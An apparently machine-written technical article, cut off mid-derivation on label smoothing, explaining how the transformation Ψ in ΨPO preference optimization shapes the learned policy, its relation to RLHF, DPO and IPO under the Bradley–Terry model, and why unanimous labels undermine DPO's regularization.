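# How the choice of Ψ changes what ΨPO preference optimization learns

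## The ΨPO objective and what its transformation controls

Ψ-preference optimization, or ΨPO, is a family of objectives for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. A developer shows raters two responses to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, then trains the model to produce the preferred kind of response more often while staying close to the original model. The objectives differ only in the function Ψ (psi), which turns the probability of a preference into a score.

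*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) introduced the ΨPO family to compare two methods already in use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, which gives every response a number, and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss. It is hard to see what either method does with the preferences themselves, because RLHF is described through a reward and DPO through a loss. Azar and colleagues therefore wrote an objective expressed only in terms of preferences, and recovered both methods from it as special cases under an assumption about how people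 choose.

### Prompts, raters and two policies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Raters compare responses drawn from a comparison distribution μ, which might be an earlier version of the model, a mixture of several models, or whatever produced an existing dataset.

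The preference probability p(y ≻ y') is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y' for the given prompt. If 70 percent of raters would pick y, then p(y ≻ y') = 0.7 and p(y' ≻ y) = 0.3, since the two probabilities sum to one. A response compared with itself scores 0.5. A dataset contains only individual choices, each like one toss of a coin with bias p, so p is never observed directly. The algebra below treats p as known to separate the effect of Ψ from sampling noise.

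The second policy is the reference policy πref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far π has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / πref(y) )

The sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A response that is ten times as likely as under the reference contributes log 10 (about 2.3) times its new probability. The objective subtracts this sum as a penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response and lose most of the reference model's abilities.

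### The objective and its solution

The ΨPO objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) ] − τ KL(π ‖ πref)

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from μ, and the average E also runs over prompts. Ψ can be any nondecreasing function from [0, 1] to the real numbers. The regularization strength τ is a positive number, and a larger τ keeps the policy nearer to πref. Notation varies on this point. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, write β for the same weight, while Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write the weight as 1/β, so that their larger β means a weaker penalty.

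The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Each prompt can have its own distribution over responses, so it is enough to solve for one prompt. Since μ supplies the opponent y' independently of the policy, one can average over opponents first. Call the result g(y), the mean of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over opponents drawn from μ. The objective becomes

Σ π(y) g(y) − τ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / πref(y) )

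Dividing by τ does not move the maximum. Writing g(y)/τ as log exp(g(y)/τ) then lets the two sums merge:

Σ π(y) log( πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / π(y) )

The numerator looks almost like a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum, and let π∗(y) = πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z. Substituting π∗ gives

−KL(π ‖ π∗) + log Z

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments coincide. The unique best policy is therefore π∗ itself:

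π∗(y) ∝ πref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ)

The argument requires g to be finite, a condition that fails for the logit when raters are unanimous. Otherwise, it holds for any Ψ and any pattern of preferences, including cyclic ones. The solution is the standard one for RLHF, with g in place of the reward.

So the whole table of pairwise preferences reaches the policy through one number per response. ΨPO does not assume that people carry a scalar reward in their heads, yet it manufactures a scalar all the same, and Ψ determines how. For any two responses that the reference policy can produce,

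π∗(y) / π∗(y') = ( πref(y) / πref(y') ) · exp( (g(y) − g(y')) / τ )

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, 80 percent of raters prefer A, πref and μ are both uniform, and τ = 1. With the identity Ψ(p) = p, g is the average win rate. A is compared with itself half the time and with B the other half, so A scores (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 and B scores 0.35. The gap of 0.3 makes A about 1.35 times as likely as B, which gives A a probability of 57 percent. With the logit Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)), g is the average log-odds. The scores are then 0.693 and −0.693, which makes A four times as likely as B and gives A a probability of 80 percent.

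A response's score also depends on μ, the distribution of responses it is compared against. For the identity Ψ and any number of responses above two, Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a consistent order from best to worst and prove that a suitable μ can place the best response at any rank except the last. Comparing two choices of Ψ is therefore informative only when μ is the same for both.

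### Units drop out, shape remains

The example above seems to show that the logit moves the policy much further than the identity does. Much of that difference is a matter of units. Replace Ψ by aΨ + b, with a positive. Every score g(y) turns into a·g(y) + b, and the solution becomes

πref(y) · exp( (a·g(y) + b)/τ ) = exp(b/τ) · πref(y) · exp( g(y)/(τ/a) )

The factor exp(b/τ) is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, leaving the solution for the original Ψ with regularization strength τ/a. For example, expressing preferences in percent multiplies the identity by 100, and a developer who also multiplies τ by 100 gets the same policy. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 also only rescales Ψ, so rescaling τ by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged. Comparing two transformations at equal τ therefore mixes a difference in shape with a difference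 in scale, and a fair experiment has to tune τ for each.

The cancellation works only if a is the same for every prompt. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when it varies. The paper starts from the observation that people agree far more about "1 + 1 = ?" than about the best US city to live in, and it generalizes ΨPO by replacing Ψ(p) with f(x)Ψ(p), where f(x) is a positive factor that depends on the prompt. By the same algebra, this gives each prompt its own regularization strength, τ/f(x), which no single change of τ can undo. In the version closest to DPO, Ψ is the logit and f(x) is smaller where raters agree more, so those prompts carry a heavier KL penalty. A shift b that varied by prompt would still have no effect, since it cancels within each prompt.

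### What the slope shows

The units of Ψ do not matter, so transformations differ in where they are steep and where they are flat. If a response's preference probability against some opponent rises by a small amount Δ, its score against that opponent rises by roughly Δ times the slope of Ψ at that probability. The table gives the slope for three transformations.

| Transformation | Slope at p | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
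|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm, log p | 1/p | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| Logit, log(p/(1−p)) | 1/(p(1−p)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 | 1,001 |

Values are comparable only within a row, because rescaling Ψ multiplies its whole row by a constant. Under the identity, a small increase in preference probability counts the same wherever it occurs. An increase at 0.999 counts about half as much as the same increase at 0.5 under the logarithm, and about 250 times as much under the logit.

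The same is true of finite changes. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, so the log-odds rise by log 1.5, or about 0.405. For a response that starts at 0.99, the same rise takes the odds from 99 to 148.5, which gives a probability of 148.5/149.5, or about 0.9933. Both improvements raise the logit by the same amount, but in a population of 1,000 raters, the first means winning over 100 people and the second about three. Azar and colleagues say this property of the logit "may be undesirable".

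That equality affects the choice between responses when Ψ is averaged over opponents. Suppose μ puts equal weight on two opponents. Response C beats the first with probability 0.9933 and the second with probability 0.50. Response D beats the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.60. C and D have the same average log-odds, so training with the logit would not change the odds of D against C. Their average win rates are 0.747 and 0.795, so training with the identity and τ = 0.1 would multiply those odds by about 1.6.

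Setting τ = 1 for the identity and τ = 4 for the logit matches their slopes at p = 0.5, which removes the difference of scale from the earlier example with responses A and B. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, both transformations give it a share of 52.5 percent. At 80 percent agreement, the identity gives A 57 percent and the logit gives it 59 percent. At 99 percent the shares are 62 and 76 percent, and at 99.9 percent the identity's share is still about 62 percent while the logit's is 85 percent. Once τ has been adjusted, the choice between these two transformations matters little near an even split, and almost all of the difference between them comes from lopsided pairs.

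The table can mislead about the logarithm because it covers only the upper half of the probability range. When one response has a preference probability of 0.99, its opponent has 0.01, where the logarithm's slope is 100, almost the same as the logit's 101. Under the logarithm, a near-certain win adds little to the winner's score, while a near-certain loss takes a great deal from the loser's. With only A and B, and μ uniform, the gap between their scores is exactly half the gap under the logit, so halving τ for the logarithm gives the same policy as the logit. With three or more responses, the two policies can differ even after τ is adjusted.

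Ψ may also be flat over some intervals. For example, a step function at p = 0.5 satisfies the definition. With this Ψ, a response's score depends only on which opponents it beats or loses to by majority, so a 51 percent majority counts the same as a 99 percent one.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive nearly the same family of objectives from two conditions that a measure of a model's quality must meet to respect the preference data. For a single prompt, response and opponent, the measure must increase with the preference probability p. For mixtures of prompts, responses or opponents, it must average over them in proportion to how often they occur. The only measures that meet both conditions are averages of h(p), where h is their notation for Ψ and must be strictly increasing. The second condition explains why the transformation is applied to each probability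 before averaging, since applying it to the average would violate that condition. The two conditions give no reason to prefer one h over another. Different choices, they write, "stretch preference probabilities in some regions while contracting them in others".

### The transformation and the loss function

Most code for preference training contains no Ψ. It contains a loss function, and the two are easy to confuse. Let y_w be the response that the rater chose and y_l the one that lost. Define the margin z as

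z = τ · [ log( π(y_w)/πref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/πref(y_l) ) ]

The margin is positive when training has shifted the policy towards the winner, relative to the reference. Many algorithms minimize the average of a convex function f(z) over a dataset. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this family GPO. DPO uses the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)). Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues derived by setting Ψ to the identity, uses the squared loss (z − 1)², up to scaling. SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z).

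*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a January 2026 survey by Raheja and Pochhi, uses the first family's name for this second family. It defines "the ΨPO objective" as the average of Ψ(z) for a convex function Ψ on the real line, credits the definition to Azar and colleagues, and lists the logistic, squared and hinge losses as choices of Ψ. The original objective from Azar and colleagues instead applies Ψ to a preference probability, which depends on the raters and does not change during training, and the policy maximizes the result minus an explicit KL penalty. In the survey's version, Ψ acts on a margin that changes at every training step, the policy minimizes the result, and the reference model enters only through the ratios inside z.

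The two kinds of function are not interchangeable. All three of the survey's functions decrease between 0 and 1, so none is a valid Ψ in the original sense, and using one there would train the model to give the responses that raters reject. The identity function, which gave IPO its name, does not yield a usable objective in the survey's formula. Using it there would mean minimizing the average margin, which can fall without limit, and flipping the sign would only let the margin rise without limit.

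With only two responses, the two families can be linked directly, because every loss implies a transformation. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer A to B. Minimizing the average logistic loss then gives A a margin over B of log(p/(1−p)), which is the logit. The squared loss gives a margin of 2p − 1, which is the identity up to scale and shift. The hinge loss gives a margin of 1 for any p strictly between 0.5 and 1, which amounts to a step function.

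With more responses, the correspondence mostly fails because one number per response has to fit all the pairs at once. Tang and colleagues show that minimizing f is equivalent to fitting rewards with f and then solving the KL-penalized problem for those rewards, but they can identify the fitted rewards in only a few cases. For the squared loss, the fitted rewards equal the average win rate up to a constant, for any preferences. For the logistic loss, they equal the true rewards up to a constant if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which p(y ≻ y') is a sigmoid function of the difference between the rewards of y and y'.

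The penalties differ as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that does use the name GPO, summarizes the expansion of f around a margin of zero. The linear term pushes winners up relative to losers. The quadratic term penalizes the squared margin, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. This penalty is computed on pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty averages over responses the policy produces. The policy can therefore drift on responses outside the dataset without increasing the quadratic penalty.

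For this reason, Zhang and Ranganath put ΨPO and the IPO loss in separate classes, even though the IPO loss was derived from ΨPO. Ignoring the penalty, increasing the ΨPO objective by definition increases the transformed win rate, but decreasing a loss such as DPO's doesn't guarantee an increase. In their example, an update ranks the dataset's pairs more accurately but moves probability onto poor responses outside the dataset, so the loss improves while the win rate falls.

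## The logit when Bradley–Terry holds: reward-based RLHF

Setting Ψ to the logit turns the ΨPO objective into the objective of reward-based RLHF, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. That model gives every response a single number, its reward r(y), and lets a preference probability depend only on the difference between two rewards:

p(y ≻ y') = σ( r(y) − r(y') ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

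The sigmoid function σ maps a difference of 0 to 0.5, a difference of 1 to about 0.73 and a difference of 3 to about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. The scale is fixed, because each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.72.

Ernst Zermelo described the Bradley–Terry model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). One way to derive the model starts from the rule that the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Those odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so the odds of A against C must be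 3.5, which is a probability of about 0.78. This rule is a strong restriction. With ten responses, nine reward differences determine the preference probabilities for all 45 pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived by assuming that each rater perceives a response's reward plus a random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives the sigmoid, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes in its primer on RLHF. Normally distributed errors instead give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logit with the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

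### From preference probabilities to rewards

Proposition 1 of Azar and colleagues states that, when Bradley–Terry holds, ΨPO with the logit, RLHF and DPO all have the same optimal policy. The proof begins by writing the sigmoid as a ratio:

p(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / ( exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')) )

The probability of the opposite preference has the same denominator, with exp(r(y')) on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds, exp(r(y) − r(y')). The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so

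Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) = r(y) − r(y')

The logit has undone the sigmoid. Averaging over opponents drawn from μ then gives the score of a response:

g(y) = r(y) − m, where m is the mean reward of the opponents

Since m is the same for every y, it comes out of the average over the policy, and the ΨPO objective becomes

E[ r(y) ] − τ KL(π ‖ πref) − m

This is the RLHF objective minus a constant. Both therefore have the same solution, π∗(y) ∝ πref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

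Minimizing the DPO loss gives the same policy. As in the two-response case, the loss on a pair is smallest when the margin equals the log-odds, which under Bradley–Terry are r(y) − r(y'). The policy π∗ has that margin for every pair, so no policy has a lower loss. The whole argument assumes finite rewards, and a preference that holds with probability 1 would require an infinite reward difference.

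The proof also shows that the logit recovers the rewards exactly because preferences follow Bradley–Terry. If raters' errors were normal instead, the probit would recover them exactly, and the logit would do so only approximately.

The comparison distribution μ enters the objective only through m, so it does not affect the optimal policy. When Zhang and Ranganath trained with RLHF, they could therefore score the policy's response by its reward alone. For other choices of Ψ, they also had to sample a response from the original model for comparison.

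In practice, rewards have to be estimated from limited data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that estimating separate scores for N responses takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, whereas a typical dataset compares each response only once, giving N/2 comparisons. A reward model therefore has to generalize from features of the text. The paper's bound on the error in an estimated reward difference contains the slope of the logit, so the same error in a probability raises the bound about 25 times as much near 0.99 as near 0.5.

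### Three responses with known rewards

Suppose a prompt has three responses, U, V and W, with rewards 3, 1 and 0. Raters prefer U to V with probability 0.881, U to W with probability 0.953 and V to W with probability 0.731. Both πref and μ are uniform, and a response compared with itself wins with probability 0.5.

| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average log-odds | 1.667 | −0.333 | −1.333 |
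| Average win rate | 0.778 | 0.450 | 0.272 |
| Policy, logit, τ = 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Policy, identity, τ = 1 | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| Policy, identity, τ = 0.25 | 0.713 | 0.192 | 0.094 |

Each response's average log-odds equal its reward minus the mean reward, 4/3. With the logit and τ = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' odds. For example, raters pick U over V 7.4 times as often as V over U, so the policy produces U 7.4 times as often as V. Under Luce's choice axiom, which Hamilton and colleagues list among the foundations of Bradley–Terry, 0.844 is also the share of raters who would choose U if they saw all three responses together.

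With the identity at τ = 1, the policy barely moves from one third each, mostly because the identity is in units of probability rather than log-odds. Lowering τ to 0.25 makes the slope of the scaled identity match the logit's at p = 0.5, as in the earlier example with A and B.

Under the identity, the result still depends on μ. At τ = 0.25, U gets a probability of 0.635 if every opponent is W and 0.724 if every opponent is U. The logit gives 0.844 in both cases.

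If U's reward rises from 3 to 6, raters prefer it to V with probability 0.993 and to W with probability 0.998. U's average win rate rises only from 0.778 to 0.830, and no reward could lift it above 0.833 because the average includes U's comparison with itself, which stays at 0.5. Under the logit at τ = 1, the policy's odds of producing U against either other response grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. The next table gives the policy's probability of producing U in the two cases.

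| Transformation | Top reward 3 | Top reward 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, τ = 1 | 0.844 | 0.991 |
| Identity, τ = 1 | 0.430 | 0.450 |
| Identity, τ = 0.25 | 0.713 | 0.776 |
| Identity, τ = 0.165 | 0.845 | 0.900 |
| Identity, τ = 0.086 | 0.976 | 0.991 |

At τ = 0.165, the identity nearly matches the logit on the original rewards, for V and W as well as U. A developer with only that prompt could hardly tell the two transformations apart after tuning τ. Matching the logit at the higher reward takes τ = 0.086, which overshoots on the original prompt. A training run normally uses one τ for all prompts, so tuning cannot remove the difference when some prompts have much more lopsided preferences than others.

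### Agreement without a penalty

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under Bradley–Terry with finite rewards and no KL penalty, every strictly increasing Ψ has the same best policies, for any μ. A response with a higher reward has a higher preference probability against every opponent. Applying an increasing Ψ to these probabilities and averaging over opponents keeps the responses in the same order, so the response with the highest reward has the highest score. Without a penalty, the best policy gives that response all the probability. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good.

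Strictness is necessary. If Ψ is the step function that equals 1 for a majority win and 0 otherwise, and μ always produces W, then U and V both score 1 because each beats W by a majority. A policy that always produces V therefore does as well as one that always produces U.

The result also depends on Bradley–Terry. Responses C and D in the earlier example had equal average log-odds but different average win rates, so without a penalty the identity would rank D above C and the logit would rank them equally. These preferences violate Bradley–Terry because C's log-odds are 0.405 higher than D's against one opponent and 0.405 lower against the other, while the model requires the same difference against both. The example from Chen and colleagues must also violate Bradley–Terry, since μ can lower the best response in the identity's ranking only when preferences violate the model.

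### Whether a reward model needs more than the right order

If all increasing transformations agree on the best response, a reward model might only need to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues argue for this because an increasing transformation of the true reward may change the preference probabilities but "won't affect optimization results". They call the correct-ranking requirement order consistency and use it to justify a simpler reward model. An ordinary classifier looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the logit of that prediction serves as the reward.

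Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models and two datasets, with a separate "golden" reward model in place of human raters. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less when labels were noisy, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong. They tested every run with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses, here 500, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Applying any increasing transformation to the rewards leaves that choice unchanged, so the test could not detect a reward model that ranks responses well but spaces their scores badly. They chose this test partly because reinforcement learning across 12,000 setups would have taken too much computation.

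With a KL penalty, the policy depends on exp(g(y)/τ), so the gaps between scores affect it as well as their order. In the example with rewards 3, 1 and 0, a perfect classifier would learn the average win rates. Their logits are 1.25, −0.20 and −0.98, which at τ = 1 give U a probability of 0.746, where the true rewards give 0.844. A reward model with scores of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 also ranks the responses perfectly, yet at τ = 1 it gives each a probability of about one third. With a weaker penalty, small gaps have a larger effect. At τ = 0.0005, a gap of 0.001 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which illustrates the warning in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that policy optimization can magnify small errors in the rewards.

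*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a penalty, any reward that ranks responses correctly still produces an optimal policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. The proof assumes that the reference policy can produce every response and that the responses are not all equally good. The theorem sets no minimum for the gain. In the example, the reference policy's average true reward is 1.333. Optimizing the scores of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 raises it to 1.334, while optimizing the true rewards raises it to 2.65.

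A loss that recovers the ranking of responses but not their reward values may still be useful when labels are unreliable. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a sigmoid-shaped loss of this kind. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40 percent of labels flipped, the model's win rate against reference responses was 60.7 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for DPO. With no flipped labels, the win rates were 63.3 and 60.3 percent. All methods used the same regularization strength of 0.1, so some of the advantage could come from the scale of the loss.

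Spacing also affects how fast training proceeds. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model assigns nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy is likely to produce, however accurate its ranking. To test this, they shrank the gaps in a ground-truth reward without changing any ranking. In separate runs, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this reward and on five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Over six epochs, the ground-truth reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly ranked model than with less accurate ones. They had put all the rewards on the same scale, so units do not explain the difference. They also prove that a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which fits the results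 of Sun and colleagues. The experiment measures speed, though, and gives little evidence about the policy that unlimited training would reach. Training for longer on a less accurate reward model can eventually lower the true reward.

The logit may not space rewards correctly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that Bradley–Terry infers the size of an improvement from how often raters choose it. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements about the same reward difference. This is a problem because the KL penalty works like a budget that all prompts share. In the example, the logit policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.57 when the top reward is 3 and 1.04 when it is 6, so near-unanimous preferences use up more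 of the budget whether or not they concern anything important.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which response won can always find the most preferred model among those it is allowed to choose. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Models trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56 percent lower than DPO's, though some advantage was to be expected because DPO was not trained on the amounts.

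## Unanimous preferences: infinite log-odds and the loss of regularization

When raters are unanimous, the log-odds are infinite, so the exact solution of the ΨPO objective no longer applies to the logit. Azar and colleagues gave this case as their reason for replacing the logit with a bounded function such as the identity.

### Two responses and a certain winner

Suppose a prompt has two responses, y1 and y2, every rater prefers y1, and both πref and μ are uniform. It is easiest to begin just short of certainty. If a fraction p of raters prefer y1, the average log-odds of the two responses differ by log(p/(1−p)), so the logit gives

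π∗(y1) = σ( log(p/(1−p)) / τ )

As p approaches 1, the log-odds grow without limit. Dividing them by τ does not change that, however large τ is, so the probability of y2 goes to 0 for every τ. Under the identity, y1 has an average win rate of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and y2 has 0.25, which gives

π∗(y1) = σ( 1/(2τ) )

The table gives the winner's probability under both transformations.

| Transformation | Share preferring y1 | τ = 10 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
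|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.800 | over 0.999 |
| Logit | 0.99 | 0.613 | 0.990 | over 0.999 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.574 | 0.953 |
| Identity | 0.99 | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.993 |
| Identity | 1 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.993 |

The KL penalty is bounded here, so it cannot offset the unlimited gain in average log-odds when Ψ is the logit. Moving from the uniform policy to one that always produces y1 increases the penalty by τ log 2, or about 6.9 at τ = 10. When Ψ is the identity, the same move raises the average win rate by only 0.25, which is too little to offset the penalty at τ = 10.

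The jump in the logit's third row happens very close to p = 1. At τ = 10, one dissenter among 1,000 raters lowers the winner's probability to 0.67, and for that probability to reach 0.99, fewer than about one rater in 10²⁰ could dissent. Real populations are unlikely to agree that closely, so if developers knew the true preferences, a large τ would still keep the policy near the reference. But developers have to estimate those preferences from labels, and a small set of labels can easily be unanimous.

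### Certainty from a few labels

If 80 percent of raters prefer y1 to y2, the chance that all n independent labels favor y1 is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 percent for three labels, 33 percent for five and 11 percent for ten. When all the labels agree, the observed frequency is 1, and putting it into the logit gives a policy that never produces y2, even though a fifth of raters would have chosen it.

With one label, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, and one time in five it favors the response that most raters reject. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) say that each pair usually has one label, or at most a few. Disagreement is also common. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20 to 40 percent of preferences to be incorrect or ambiguous, with both human and AI annotators.

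DPO never computes an observed frequency, but its loss also favors infinite log-odds when a pair has only one label. The logistic loss on such a pair keeps falling towards zero as the margin z rises, so no finite margin minimizes it. Fisch and colleagues prove that when each response appears in only one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, training drives the winner's odds against the loser to infinity, relative to the reference, for any regularization strength. They write that the strength "can limit the speed" of this growth but not its end point.

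The proof also shows that a policy must take the losers' probabilities to zero to minimize the loss, but it need only keep the winners' probabilities positive, however small. Nearly all the probability may therefore go to responses that appear in no comparison.

One label per pair does not always have this effect, because responses may appear in several pairs. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, once each. Raising any response's score improves the fit to one comparison and worsens the fit to another. The loss is smallest when all three scores are equal, which returns the reference policy. The Bradley–Terry fit is finite if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In a dataset that compares each response only once, which Sun and colleagues described as typical, no pair meets this condition.

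Theoretical work often excludes the unanimous case by assumption. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the logistic loss has an infinite minimizer when the preference probability is 1, and they assume for their main results that probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the DPO loss attains its minimum on the data. Such guarantees do not describe training to convergence on data with one label per pair.

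### Two experiments with three responses

Azar and colleagues checked the argument on a problem with three responses, ya, yb and yc, and a policy with one free parameter for each. They trained with DPO and with IPO for 18,000 Adam steps, drawing nine pairs at a time from a tiny dataset. They ran each method with ten random seeds at several values of τ, and the results barely varied across seeds.

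The first dataset has one label for each pair, and the labels rank ya first, yb second and yc third. DPO converged to a policy that always produces ya at every τ, while IPO gave all three responses appreciable probability when τ was large. Spreading the three scores further apart lowers the DPO loss on every pair, so no finite scores minimize it. With uniform πref and μ, the observed average win rates of ya, yb and yc are 0.833, 0.5 and 0.167. When Ψ is the identity, the resulting policy gives ya a probability of 34 percent at τ = 10, 45 percent at τ = 1 and 96 percent at τ = 0.1.

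The second experiment was meant to show that DPO excludes a response that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO again ignored the reference policy at every τ, while IPO changed the probability of the "unobserved action" gradually with τ. As printed, however, the dataset contains only two comparisons, one in which ya beats yb and one in which yb beats ya. With a uniform reference, the DPO loss on those is

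log(1 + exp(−z)) + log(1 + exp(z)), with z = τ · log( π(ya)/π(yb) )

The third response, yc, does not appear in this formula because its parameter cancels out of the ratio, so the gradient on that parameter is exactly zero at every step. The loss is smallest when ya and yb are equally likely, whatever the probability of yc. A run that starts from the uniform policy should therefore leave yc at about one third, apart from sampling noise. The IPO loss on the same two comparisons depends only on the same ratio, so it would leave yc there too. According to an appendix to the paper, the IPO loss has infinitely many minimizers whenever a response is never compared.

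The printed dataset therefore cannot have produced the reported curves. The paper describes the pair of ya and yc as unobserved, so a third comparison, in which yb beats yc, may be missing from the text, though this is a guess. With that comparison added, DPO would reduce yc's probability to zero at every τ. IPO would give yc 32 percent at τ = 10, 23 percent at τ = 1 and 0.3 percent at τ = 0.1, which matches the gradual change in the reported curves.

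The claim about exclusion can be shown without the experiment for responses that have lost at least once and never won. Lowering such a response's score improves the fit to its own comparisons and affects no others, so DPO pushes its probability to zero. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once. The DPO loss does not constrain the probability of a response that raters never compared.

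### Finite rewards and early stopping

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust than DPO to unanimous preferences in practice, even though developers usually fit RLHF reward models with the same logistic loss. Only infinite rewards would fit labels of 0 and 1 exactly, but regularized training keeps the rewards finite, so the reward model underfits those labels. Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy even when Bradley–Terry fails, but only if the loss has a finite minimizer, which rules out the unanimous case.

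Any finite reward gap R restores the effect of τ, since the winner's probability in the two-response example becomes σ(R/τ). With R = 3, that is 57 percent at τ = 10 and 95 percent at τ = 1. The gap stays finite because of how developers train the reward model. If they trained a flexible one to convergence on single labels, without regularization, its rewards would also grow without limit. Some developers also bound the reward explicitly.

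DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, but its training can stop early. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin z has size σ(−z), which falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6, so progress slows long before the policy becomes deterministic. If training stops early, τ still affects the policy. In the two-response example, a margin of 4.6 gives the winner a probability of 61 percent at τ = 10 and near certainty at τ = 0.1. DPO therefore ignores τ only at the end of training, and a run that stops at a given loss stays closer to the reference when τ is larger.

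It is hard to choose when to stop training because pairs progress at different rates. In a simplified model that Fisch and colleagues analyze, the preferred response's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar, so stopping early enough to protect similar pairs leaves others undertrained. Houliston and colleagues add that DPO can keep lowering the probability of a rejected response that is already unlikely, which may raise the probability of unrelated responses.

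Fisch and colleagues propose reward-model distillation, which brings the reward model back without reinforcement learning. The developer first fits a reward model r to the comparisons, then trains the policy to minimize

( r(y) − r(y') − z )²

where z is now the policy's margin of y over y'. The target is a finite number for each pair, in place of a label that no finite margin can satisfy. If the pairs cover all possible responses and r is finite, the minimizer is exactly the RLHF policy for r. The logit stays in place, but the quality of the result depends on r. A reward model that has itself overfitted would hand the policy very large targets.

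### Label smoothing as a bounded transformation

Another remedy changes the labels. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong, with ε below one half, and minimizes

(1 − ε) · log(1 + exp(−z)) + ε · log(1 + exp(z))

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) traces this loss to Mitchell's 2023 proposal, conservative DPO, and notes that others have used the same loss to train RLHF reward models. The loss's second term rises as z grows, so the loss has a minimum at a finite margin even for a single label.

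Smoothing amounts to a change of Ψ. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer y1, and let z be the margin of y1 over y2. A label for y1 puts weight 1 − ε on the first term, and a label for y2 puts weight ε on it. The average weight on the first term is

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

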